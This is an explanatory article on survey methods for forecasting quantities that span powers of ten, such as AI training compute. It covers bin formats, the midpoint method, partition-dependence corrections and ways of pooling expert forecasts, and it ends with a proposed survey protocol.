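In the Bundesbank paper on inflation expectations, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues tested two formats that use people's own numbers. They surveyed 811 people in Britain in 2023, first asking for a best guess of inflation over the next year. They then randomly assigned each person to the New York Fed's usual bins, the same bins centred on that person's best guess, or a new "midpoint method".

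In the midpoint method, a person first gives the lowest and highest inflation rates they consider possible, say 0% and 20%. They then choose whether inflation is more likely to be below or above the midpoint, 10%. If they choose "above", the next question splits the remaining range at 15%. If they then choose "below", the next split is at 12.5%, and another "below" leads to 11.25%. The questions stop when successive midpoints are less than 1.5 percentage points apart, and the last midpoint is recorded as the median. Splitting the ranges below and above the median in the same way gives the 25% and 75% quantiles.

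| Format in the British survey | Average forecast | Average uncertainty (percentage points) | Correlation with best guess | Average probability of deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual bins | 5.09% | 3.78 | 0.51 | 13.3% |
| Bins centred on best guess | 6.27% | 3.14 | 0.85 | 7.1% |
| Midpoint method | 6.21% | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.4% to 2.8% |

Centring the bins on people's best guesses made the average forecast similar to the midpoint method's, but people's stated uncertainty was still more than twice as high. The correlation of 0.85 is partly automatic, since the best guess determined where the bins went. Personal bins therefore seem to solve much of the problem of where to centre the bins, but not the problem of how wide to make them. The designer of a FLOP form would still have to decide whether to surround a best guess of 10^28 with bins one or two orders of magnitude wide.

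Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also describe related designs. Pavlova (2025) asked respondents for only the minimum, maximum and most likely inflation rate, and their answers showed less uncertainty and fewer forecasts of deflation than answers given with bins. Guiso and colleagues (2002) asked for the minimum, the maximum and the probability of exceeding their midpoint. For forecasts of compute, the midpoint has to be halfway between the exponents, because hardly anyone would put much probability above the arithmetic midpoint.

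### Whether people agree with their own forecasts

People often state intervals that are too narrow, so lower uncertainty isn't necessarily better. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues therefore added checks to a 2024 survey of 4,018 Americans, half of whom used the usual bins and half the midpoint method. They calculated each person's median and probability of deflation and asked whether these figures seemed about right, without revealing where they came from.

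About 60% of the midpoint group and 58% of the bin group agreed with their median, a difference that wasn't significant at the 5% level. For deflation, 56% of the midpoint group and 46% of the bin group agreed with their probability. Another 42% of the bin group said the probability should be lower. In the midpoint group, more people wanted a higher probability than a lower one, so the midpoint method probably errs in the opposite direction.

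The survey also gave some people, chosen at random, information from professional forecasters to change their expectations. Higher expected inflation made people slightly more positive about buying household goods, property and cars when expectations were measured with the midpoint method, but the estimated effects went in different directions when they were measured with bins. This is evidence that the midpoint answers reflected beliefs that affect other judgments, although the survey measured attitudes towards spending, not actual purchases.

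The best evidence on accuracy comes from the laboratory experiment described earlier, in which participants saw 20 of 100 numbers before forecasting the next draw. The midpoint method produced a typical standard deviation within 0.1 of the true value, while bins produced one that was too high by 0.58 for a symmetrical distribution and 0.77 for a skewed one. The typical mean was also closer to the true value with the midpoint method.

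The midpoint method understated the chance of a negative number by about 3 percentage points for the symmetrical distribution and 10 for the skewed one. Bins overstated it by 11 points for both. The midpoint method understated the chance because people were reluctant to name a negative number as the minimum, and any format that asks people to set their own limits may have the same problem. Participants saw a fair sample of the numbers they had to forecast. Nobody has a similar sample of the compute that future AI systems will need, so the method might still produce intervals that are too narrow there.

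People found the midpoint method no harder than bins, even though it involved more questions. In the American survey, 30 people dropped out during the midpoint questions and 40 during the bin questions, from groups of about 2,000, and the difference was not significant. The midpoint questions took an average of 123 seconds, and the bin questions took 140.

### Errors in a chain of choices

In theory, the midpoint method should resist partition dependence. A pull towards equal probabilities makes two options seem closer in likelihood but doesn't change which one seems likelier. So in the linear model, the person would make the same choices and the survey would produce the same median.

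Because each question in this method depends on earlier answers, an error in the median carries over into both quartiles (Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, 2025, *Online Appendix for A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*). People may also answer at random once the two ranges seem about equally likely. If they have no preference for higher or lower ranges, this adds noise without shifting a group's average. An "equally likely" button would avoid some of the noise, but people might use it to finish the survey faster.

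With powers of ten, the survey has to split the exponents. Suppose a forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred on 10^28 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the forecaster's limits are 10^24 and 10^34. Splitting the range in ordinary numbers would take about 19 questions just to get down to 10^28. Splitting the exponents takes four questions to find a median of about 10^28.1, if the survey stops when successive midpoints are less than half an order of magnitude apart.

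The first question would be whether the requirement is below or above 10^29. If the forecaster misread the exponent and chose "above", the median would still come out at 10^29.3 after three correct answers, about 20 times too high. The search for the 25% quantile would then start below that figure and end at about 10^27.9 instead of 10^27.3. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues suggest asking more questions so that the estimate can move back towards the true value. Here, that would lower the median only to 10^29, because the first answer would have ruled out everything lower. Repeating the first question at the end would be a better safeguard.

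The highest quarter of the forecast also makes the mean hard to estimate. If an analyst spreads its probability evenly in ordinary numbers between the 75% quantile and the forecaster's upper limit of 10^34, the mean comes out nearly 9,000 times too high. Spreading it evenly on the logarithmic scale still makes the mean about 1,400 times too high. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues recommend splitting the top quarter again for inflation forecasts, but for forecasts in powers of ten, each further split would only roughly halve the error. The midpoint method is therefore much better suited to finding a median than a mean.

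### Drawing a distribution

Graphical tools let people build a distribution by stacking markers or shaping a curve, so they can see the whole forecast as they change it. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* reports experiments that, like the Bundesbank one, controlled the numbers each participant saw. Averages, quantiles and intervals calculated from participants' drawings were more accurate than those participants gave when asked directly, for both individuals and groups.

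*Eliciting Expectations* (2024) tested similar formats for percentage changes such as investment returns, again with a known distribution. When people stated an average directly, their answers were much too high and very noisy. Volatility estimates based on their confidence intervals were unreliable. Both estimates were better when people built a full distribution. With either format, however, people could tell which of two distributions had the higher average or volatility, so the choice of format matters more for absolute figures than for comparisons.

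The distribution someone draws may also indicate how much they know. Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, found that people who drew narrower distributions tended to forecast more accurately, but people who said they were confident did not. An organiser could therefore give more weight to people who draw narrower distributions. For quantities forecast in powers of ten, width should be measured in orders of magnitude, because otherwise anyone who expects a low value will look precise.

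These results favour drawing over stating a few figures, but the scale could still affect what people draw. A drawing tool has an axis with two ends and a middle, and its columns are often bins. On a logarithmic axis, people may draw a long right tail without intending to, as McAndrew and colleagues suspected of the mpox forecasts. The tool could display the median, the mean and a 90% interval in ordinary numbers as the forecaster draws.

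A useful next experiment would be to show people numbers ranging from ten to ten million and randomly vary the axis on which they draw their forecasts. Because the researchers would know the true distribution, they could tell which axis led to better forecasts, not only whether the forecasts differed.

### Asking in two formats and averaging

Quantiles and bins can fail in different ways, so an organiser might ask each forecaster for both. A large gap between the two answers would show that the forecaster has no settled view. To get a single forecast, the organiser could average either the probabilities or the quantiles. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, which covers combining forecasts from several experts, shows that both methods give the same mean but that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution.

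Suppose a forecaster's quantiles describe a bell curve on a log scale, centred on 10^28 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and their bins describe one centred on 10^30 with a standard deviation of two. Averaging the exponents of the quantiles gives a curve centred on 10^29 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging the probabilities also gives a mean exponent of 29, but the standard deviation is about 1.9 because it includes the disagreement between the two answers.

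Averaging the two medians in ordinary numbers would instead give about 5 × 10^29, since the larger figure dominates. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because the chance of exceeding 10^30 is the same on a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. It is also safer when the forecaster may be overconfident. Neither method removes a bias that affects both answers, and averaging only reduces a bias that affects one of them.

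### Epidemics and bins that were hard to set

The COVID-19 pandemic forced forecasters to give up bins because their targets were no longer percentages. The US influenza contest had used as many as 131 bins between 0% and 13%, according to Wadsworth and colleagues. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) explains that percentages suited bins because they rarely went outside a range that organisers could set beforehand. The COVID-19 targets were all counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for places as small as a county and as large as the whole country.

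The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of academic teams, asked for up to 23 quantiles instead of probabilities for fixed bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues write in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021) that the range of outcomes varied so much between places and over time that a sensible set of bins might not have been feasible, especially under time pressure. With quantiles, the same format could be used for a county with three deaths and a country with thousands.

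The teams' forecasts came from computer models, so this experience shows how hard bins are to set, but not how they affect human judgment. Logarithmic bins might have worked for the models, since about 170 of them, each ending 10% above where it starts, would cover every count from one to ten million. Human forecasters can't fill in 170 bins by hand, so they would need much wider ones.

Quantiles also had drawbacks. The hub's forecasts didn't show how far values might fall below the 1% quantile or rise above the 99% quantile. Organisers also couldn't use the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability given to the actual outcome. They used a score that adds the width of each interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it, then averages over all the intervals.

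That score works badly for quantities expressed in powers of ten unless the organiser takes logarithms first. Suppose a 90% interval runs from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP and the true value is 10^25, a tenth of the lower bound. The score adds the interval's width to a penalty of 20 times the distance from the interval to the true value. Without logarithms, the width is about 10^30 and the penalty is less than 2 × 10^27, so the miss worsens the score by only about 0.2%. With base-10 logarithms, the width is 4 and the penalty is 20, so the miss makes the score six times worse.

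In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub on a log scale, adding one to every count so that zeros would have a logarithm. This changed the ranking of the models. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of a rise in cases and less for failing to predict the fall after a peak. Bosse and colleagues recommend using scores on the log scale alongside ordinary ones, because a hospital planning beds needs to know the error in patients as well as in percentages.

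## Correcting forecasts when bins have to stay

If organisers drop bins that a survey has used for years, they can no longer compare its new results with earlier ones, and a forecasting contest may need a probability for every bin to score its entrants. In both cases, organisers can still give a random part of the sample a second form with different bins. Answers from the rest of the sample remain comparable with earlier results, and comparing the two forms shows how much the bins affect the answers.

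### Estimating λ from two grids

Clemen and Ulu's linear model gives a weight of λ to an event's share of the listed bins and the rest to the forecaster's own probability. Two randomly chosen groups should have the same beliefs on average. If one answers on grid A and the other on grid B, their beliefs cancel when an analyst subtracts one average from the other, which leaves

λ = (report on B − report on A) ÷ (share of bins on B − share of bins on A)

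The analyst can then work backwards from either report:

own probability = (report − λ × share of bins) ÷ (1 − λ)

In the earlier two-grid example, the reported chance of exceeding 10^32 FLOP was 6.6% on grid A, where one of the six bins lay above 10^32, and 16.6% on grid B, where three did. The reported chances differ by 10 percentage points and the shares of bins above 10^32 differ by 33.3, so λ is 10/33.3, or 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 × 1/6, or 5 percentage points, from grid A's 6.6% leaves 1.6%. Dividing that by 1 − λ, or 0.7, gives 2.3%, the forecaster's own probability.

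The answer is exact only because the example was built with the linear model. Under Suleymanov's power model, the two reports would be 6.6% and 9.6%, and the formula would give a λ of 0.09 and a corrected probability of 5.6%, more than twice the true figure. Analysts can test whether the linear model holds by estimating λ for several events, without recruiting anyone else. If it holds, the chance of falling below 10^28 also gives a λ of 0.3. Under the power model, that chance gives a λ of 0.34, nearly four times the 0.09 from the upper tail.

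This λ may also include a preference for the middle of the form. Using two forms with the same outer limits, like those proposed earlier for language models, would avoid this.

### Noise and differences between people

Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of ten percentage points and 100 people answer on each grid. The 95% interval for λ would run from about 0.22 to 0.38, but the interval for the corrected probability would run from −2% to 6.5%. The correction magnifies sampling error because it extrapolates from grids with one and three bins above 10^32 to a hypothetical grid with none. Reducing the corrected probability's standard error to half a percentage point would take about 1,800 people per grid.

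Expert panels are much smaller. With 20 people per grid, the corrected figure would typically be wrong by 4.8 points, and the uncorrected report from grid A by 4.9. The corrected figure would still be much more accurate than the uncorrected report from grid B, and an organiser wouldn't know in advance which grid was closer to people's beliefs.

The correction can also be wrong when λ differs between people. Suppose half the group has a λ of 0.1 and believes there is a 10% chance of exceeding 10^32, while the other half has a λ of 0.5 and believes the chance is 1%. The two-grid formula correctly finds an average λ of 0.3, but it gives a corrected probability of 6.8% when the average belief is 5.5%. This is because the forecasts of people with a low λ reflect their beliefs more closely, so those beliefs get more weight in the result.

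Applying the group's λ to individuals is worse. On grid B, someone from the first half would report 14%, which the formula would change to −1.4%. Someone from the second half would report 25.5%, which it would change to 15%. The correction therefore suits only group averages, unless the analyst can estimate each person's λ.

The formula can produce impossible probabilities from real answers. In one of the studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students which business school would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. Some students divided the probability among five named schools and "none of the above", and gave Wharton a median of 30%. Others divided it between Wharton and everything else (with the same schools named), and gave Wharton a median of 60%. Wharton's shares of the categories were 1/6 and 1/2, as in the FLOP example,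 so λ is 0.9 and the corrected chance that Wharton would win is 150%.

No single λ fits those two figures, because with a λ of 0.9 nobody could report more than 25% on the six-category form. The two-category form may have pulled the students more strongly. The figures are also medians, and the formula holds only for averages. An analyst can tell that an impossible result is wrong, but a similar error on a less extreme question could produce a believable number.

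A forecast that gives every bin the same probability needs no correction, because the formula returns that same probability for any λ below 1. An organiser who can move the bin limits could therefore adjust them until each forecaster finds all the bins equally likely. But a careless forecaster would accept any limits, so the organiser would need to repeat the exercise from a different starting grid.

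### Clemen and Ulu's correction

Clemen and Ulu's own correction relies on interior additivity, which lets bias cancel when one probability is subtracted from another. If asked separate yes-or-no questions, the forecaster from the two-grid example would report a 15% chance that the value is below 10^20 and a 15% chance that it is above 10^36, though they think both are practically impossible. These add up to λ, which is 0.3. Dividing the 23.9% reported between 10^26 and 10^28 by 1 − λ, or 0.7, then gives the 34.1% that the forecaster believes.

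Clemen and Ulu tested their method in an experiment. The beliefs they inferred from people's answers showed little or no partition dependence, although *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* calls the evidence for the method preliminary.

This is encouraging, but agreement between partitions only shows that the corrected forecasts are consistent, not that they are accurate. A correction that replaced every answer with 5% would also pass this test. The method could also work poorly in the tails of a logarithmic form. Someone who considers a value below 10^20 impossible will probably answer 0% instead of 15%, which would make the estimate of λ too low.

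### Carry-over from earlier answers

Asking the same person several overlapping questions would let the analyst estimate that person's λ, but people remember their earlier answers. Suppose a forecaster reports 6.6% on grid A and would have reported 16.6% on grid B, but moves only halfway there to stay consistent. The second report is then 11.6%, which lowers the estimate of λ to 0.15 and raises the corrected probability from 2.3% to 4.8%.

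In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen, Hobbs and Kenney extended the linear model to include people's habit of carrying over earlier answers. According to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, people may give a number close to their last one or combine earlier answers using the laws of probability. For example, someone who has said 20% for "below 10^26" and 50% for "below 10^28" may answer 30% for the range between them without thinking about that range.

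With enough questions about different ranges, an analyst can use weighted least squares to estimate a person's beliefs and how much their answers shift toward equal probabilities and toward their earlier answers. This method finds the values that best fit the answers, giving noisier answers less weight.

The researchers applied the extended model to two sets of answers, one from students and one from a web survey of a broader group. They found partition dependence and carry-over for most questions and most people. The order of the questions, and whether they appeared on one page or several, changed the amount of bias, but no arrangement removed it. A statistical correction is therefore worth considering even for a carefully designed survey, though these results don't show that the corrected probabilities were closer to the truth.

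The same project tested a separate correction for overprecision that did use true values. Experts gave intervals for the thermal performance of buildings, for which the answers were known, and the researchers widened or narrowed the intervals until they contained the truth as often as they should. The adjusted intervals also did better on data left out of the fitting. The upper and lower limits usually needed very different adjustments.

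On a logarithmic scale, the analyst would stretch the interval in orders of magnitude. Suppose test questions showed that a forecaster's lower limits should be 1.5 times as far from the median and the upper limits twice as far. An interval from 10^26 to 10^31 FLOP around a median of 10^28 would then become 10^25 to 10^34. The hard part would be finding test questions as uncertain as the real one.

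### Pooling answers that differ by powers of ten

After any correction, an organiser usually wants to combine the group's forecasts into one. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 10^26, 10^28 and 10^33 FLOP, and each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean of the medians is 3.3 × 10^32, which is essentially the highest median divided by three. The geometric mean, found by averaging the exponents, is 10^29, and the median of the three is 10^28.

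The choice matters even more when the organiser pools whole distributions.

| Method | Pooled median (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles in ordinary numbers | 10^32.5 | 10^30.1 to 10^35.0 | 64% |
| Average the quantiles as exponents | 10^29.0 | 10^26.5 to 10^31.5 | 2.3% |
| Average the probabilities | 10^28.2 | 10^24.4 to 10^34.6 | 25% |
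| Take the median probability at each value | 10^28.0 | 10^25.5 to 10^30.5 | 0.4% |

Averaging exponents gives a forecast centred on 10^29, a value none of the three forecasters considers most likely. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that averaging the quantiles of two bell curves always gives another bell curve, while averaging their probabilities can give two peaks. The spread of the quantile average also does not depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If the third forecaster's median were 10^43 instead of 10^33, the standard deviation would still be 1.5 orders of magnitude.

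The last method gives the second forecaster's curve unchanged, since that forecaster is always in the middle. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite a proof that the result is the same whether the organiser takes medians of probabilities or of quantiles. Working in ordinary numbers or in exponents also gives the same result, because taking logarithms doesn't change which answer is in the middle. The drawback is that one well-informed dissenter has no influence on the tail.

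When each person gives a single estimate, the best way to combine the estimates depends on how they are distributed. According to *Analyzing lognormal data*, the geometric mean is on average more accurate than the sample median if the logarithms follow a bell curve, but it can do badly with other skewed data. *Crowd control* reports that people's estimates of large numbers are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale but have a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, so the median is generally better. In the jar-estimation experiment in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, the arithmetic mean and the median did about equally well and the geometric mean did very slightly worse. That experiment is less relevant to compute, where one answer can be a million times another.

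Crowds also tend to underestimate large quantities. In the *Crowd control* data, the logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. If the true value were one million, the median estimate would therefore tend to be about 250,000.

### Probabilities or quantiles

Researchers disagree about whether to average forecasters' probabilities or their quantiles. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two methods on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident. One argument for averaging quantiles is that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters produces a distribution that is too wide.

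Experts are often poorly calibrated, and a wider pooled forecast helps when they are. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested whether outcomes were compatible with each pooled forecast, using 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered 580 questions with known answers. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed this test in 28 studies and the probability average failed in two.

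Cooke also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, while taking the median of their averaged probabilities gave a mean error of 3.8 times. A few very large errors produced most of that difference. The geometric means of the errors were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.43.

The problem was worse in the 40 larger panels covered by *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025). One average of experts' medians was wrong by eight orders of magnitude, and panels with more experts tended to have larger errors. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that analysts should pool experts' probability distributions instead of their point estimates.

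That advice suits compute forecasts, but the error measure makes the case for it look stronger than it is. An estimate 1,000 times too high has an error of 999, while one 1,000 times too low has an error of only 0.999. Cooke also averaged the quantities themselves rather than their exponents, so one wild overestimate could dominate a panel's average. Averaging exponents would reduce its influence but would not fix the narrowness of distributions made by averaging quantiles, which is the more worrying result for anyone interested in the tails.

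Taylor and Meng review mixed results from other fields and propose a compromise between the two methods, with an adjustable setting. Choosing the setting requires past forecasts with known outcomes, which don't exist for the compute needs of transformative AI. Without them, averaging probabilities is the safer default when experts disagree by many orders of magnitude. It is also the only method in the table that suits the two-grid correction, which depends on average probabilities.

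A more cautious pooling rule would bring back the influence of the scale. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) looked for the rule that limits the worst possible loss of accuracy when the organiser doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. For medians from n experts, the best rule gives a weight of 1/n to their average and the remaining weight to the midpoint of the permitted range. With the three forecasters above and a range from 10^20 to 10^40, the pooled forecast is 10^29.7 if the organiser works in exponents. Extending the range to 10^60 raises it to 10^36.3. The rule makes sense when the limits are real, such as 0% and 100%, but not when a question writer chose them.

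### A protocol for one compute question

Suppose a survey asks how much compute, in FLOP, developers will use to train the first AI system that meets a stated definition of AGI. No published study appears to have tested the whole protocol below, and the tests of its parts used ordinary quantities.

1. Set the limits beyond any expert's range. Ask several experts who won't take part for the lowest and highest values they can imagine, then add two orders of magnitude at each end. If they name 10^24 and 10^40, the closed bins should run from 10^22 to 10^42. The margin of two orders is only reasoned. The German inflation survey showed the harm of too little room, and the Washington temperature experiment suggests that extra bins at the ends need not do much harm.

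2. Randomise the grid. Give each person one of the two forms below, which have the same limits and the same number of bins. A survey with an established form should use that as one of the two. Experiments have repeatedly shown that random assignment can detect the effect of a form, but using it to correct logarithmic forecasts is only reasoned. With a λ of 0.3, the second form should raise the reported chance of exceeding 10^32 by ten percentage points. If fewer than a few hundred people answer, treat the difference as a warning and don't publish a corrected figure as the main result.

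| Form | Limits of the closed bins (powers of ten) | Bins above 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Low values split | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 37, 42 | 3 of 9 |
| High values split | 22, 27, 32, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42 | 6 of 9 |

3. Ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles as exponents. Half the sample, chosen at random, should do this before seeing any bins and half afterwards, so that the organiser can measure carry-over. Estimate λ only from people who saw the bins first. Researchers have tested quantile questions against bins, but not as a check on a logarithmic form.

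4. Show each forecaster the median and tails that their bins imply. The screen might read: "Your answers give a 17% chance, or about 1 in 6, that the figure is above 10^32. Is that what you think?" The similar check by Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues suggests that many people will notice some of the distortion. Whether their revised forecasts are more accurate is untested, so the organiser should keep both versions and use the originals to estimate λ.

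5. Pool by averaging probabilities within each form, and report the median forecast beside the average. Cooke's studies support the first part for expert panels in general. For scoring, use the ranges that both forms share: below 10^22, 10^22 to 10^32, 10^32 to 10^42, and above 10^42. Otherwise a forecaster's score would depend partly on which form they happened to get.

6. Publish the grid with the results. Include both forms, the number of people who answered each, the average probability for every bin, and the estimates of λ for several events. Any corrected forecast should appear next to the raw one. This step is only reasoned, but it costs almost nothing, and it lets readers redo the correction with a different λ or a different model.
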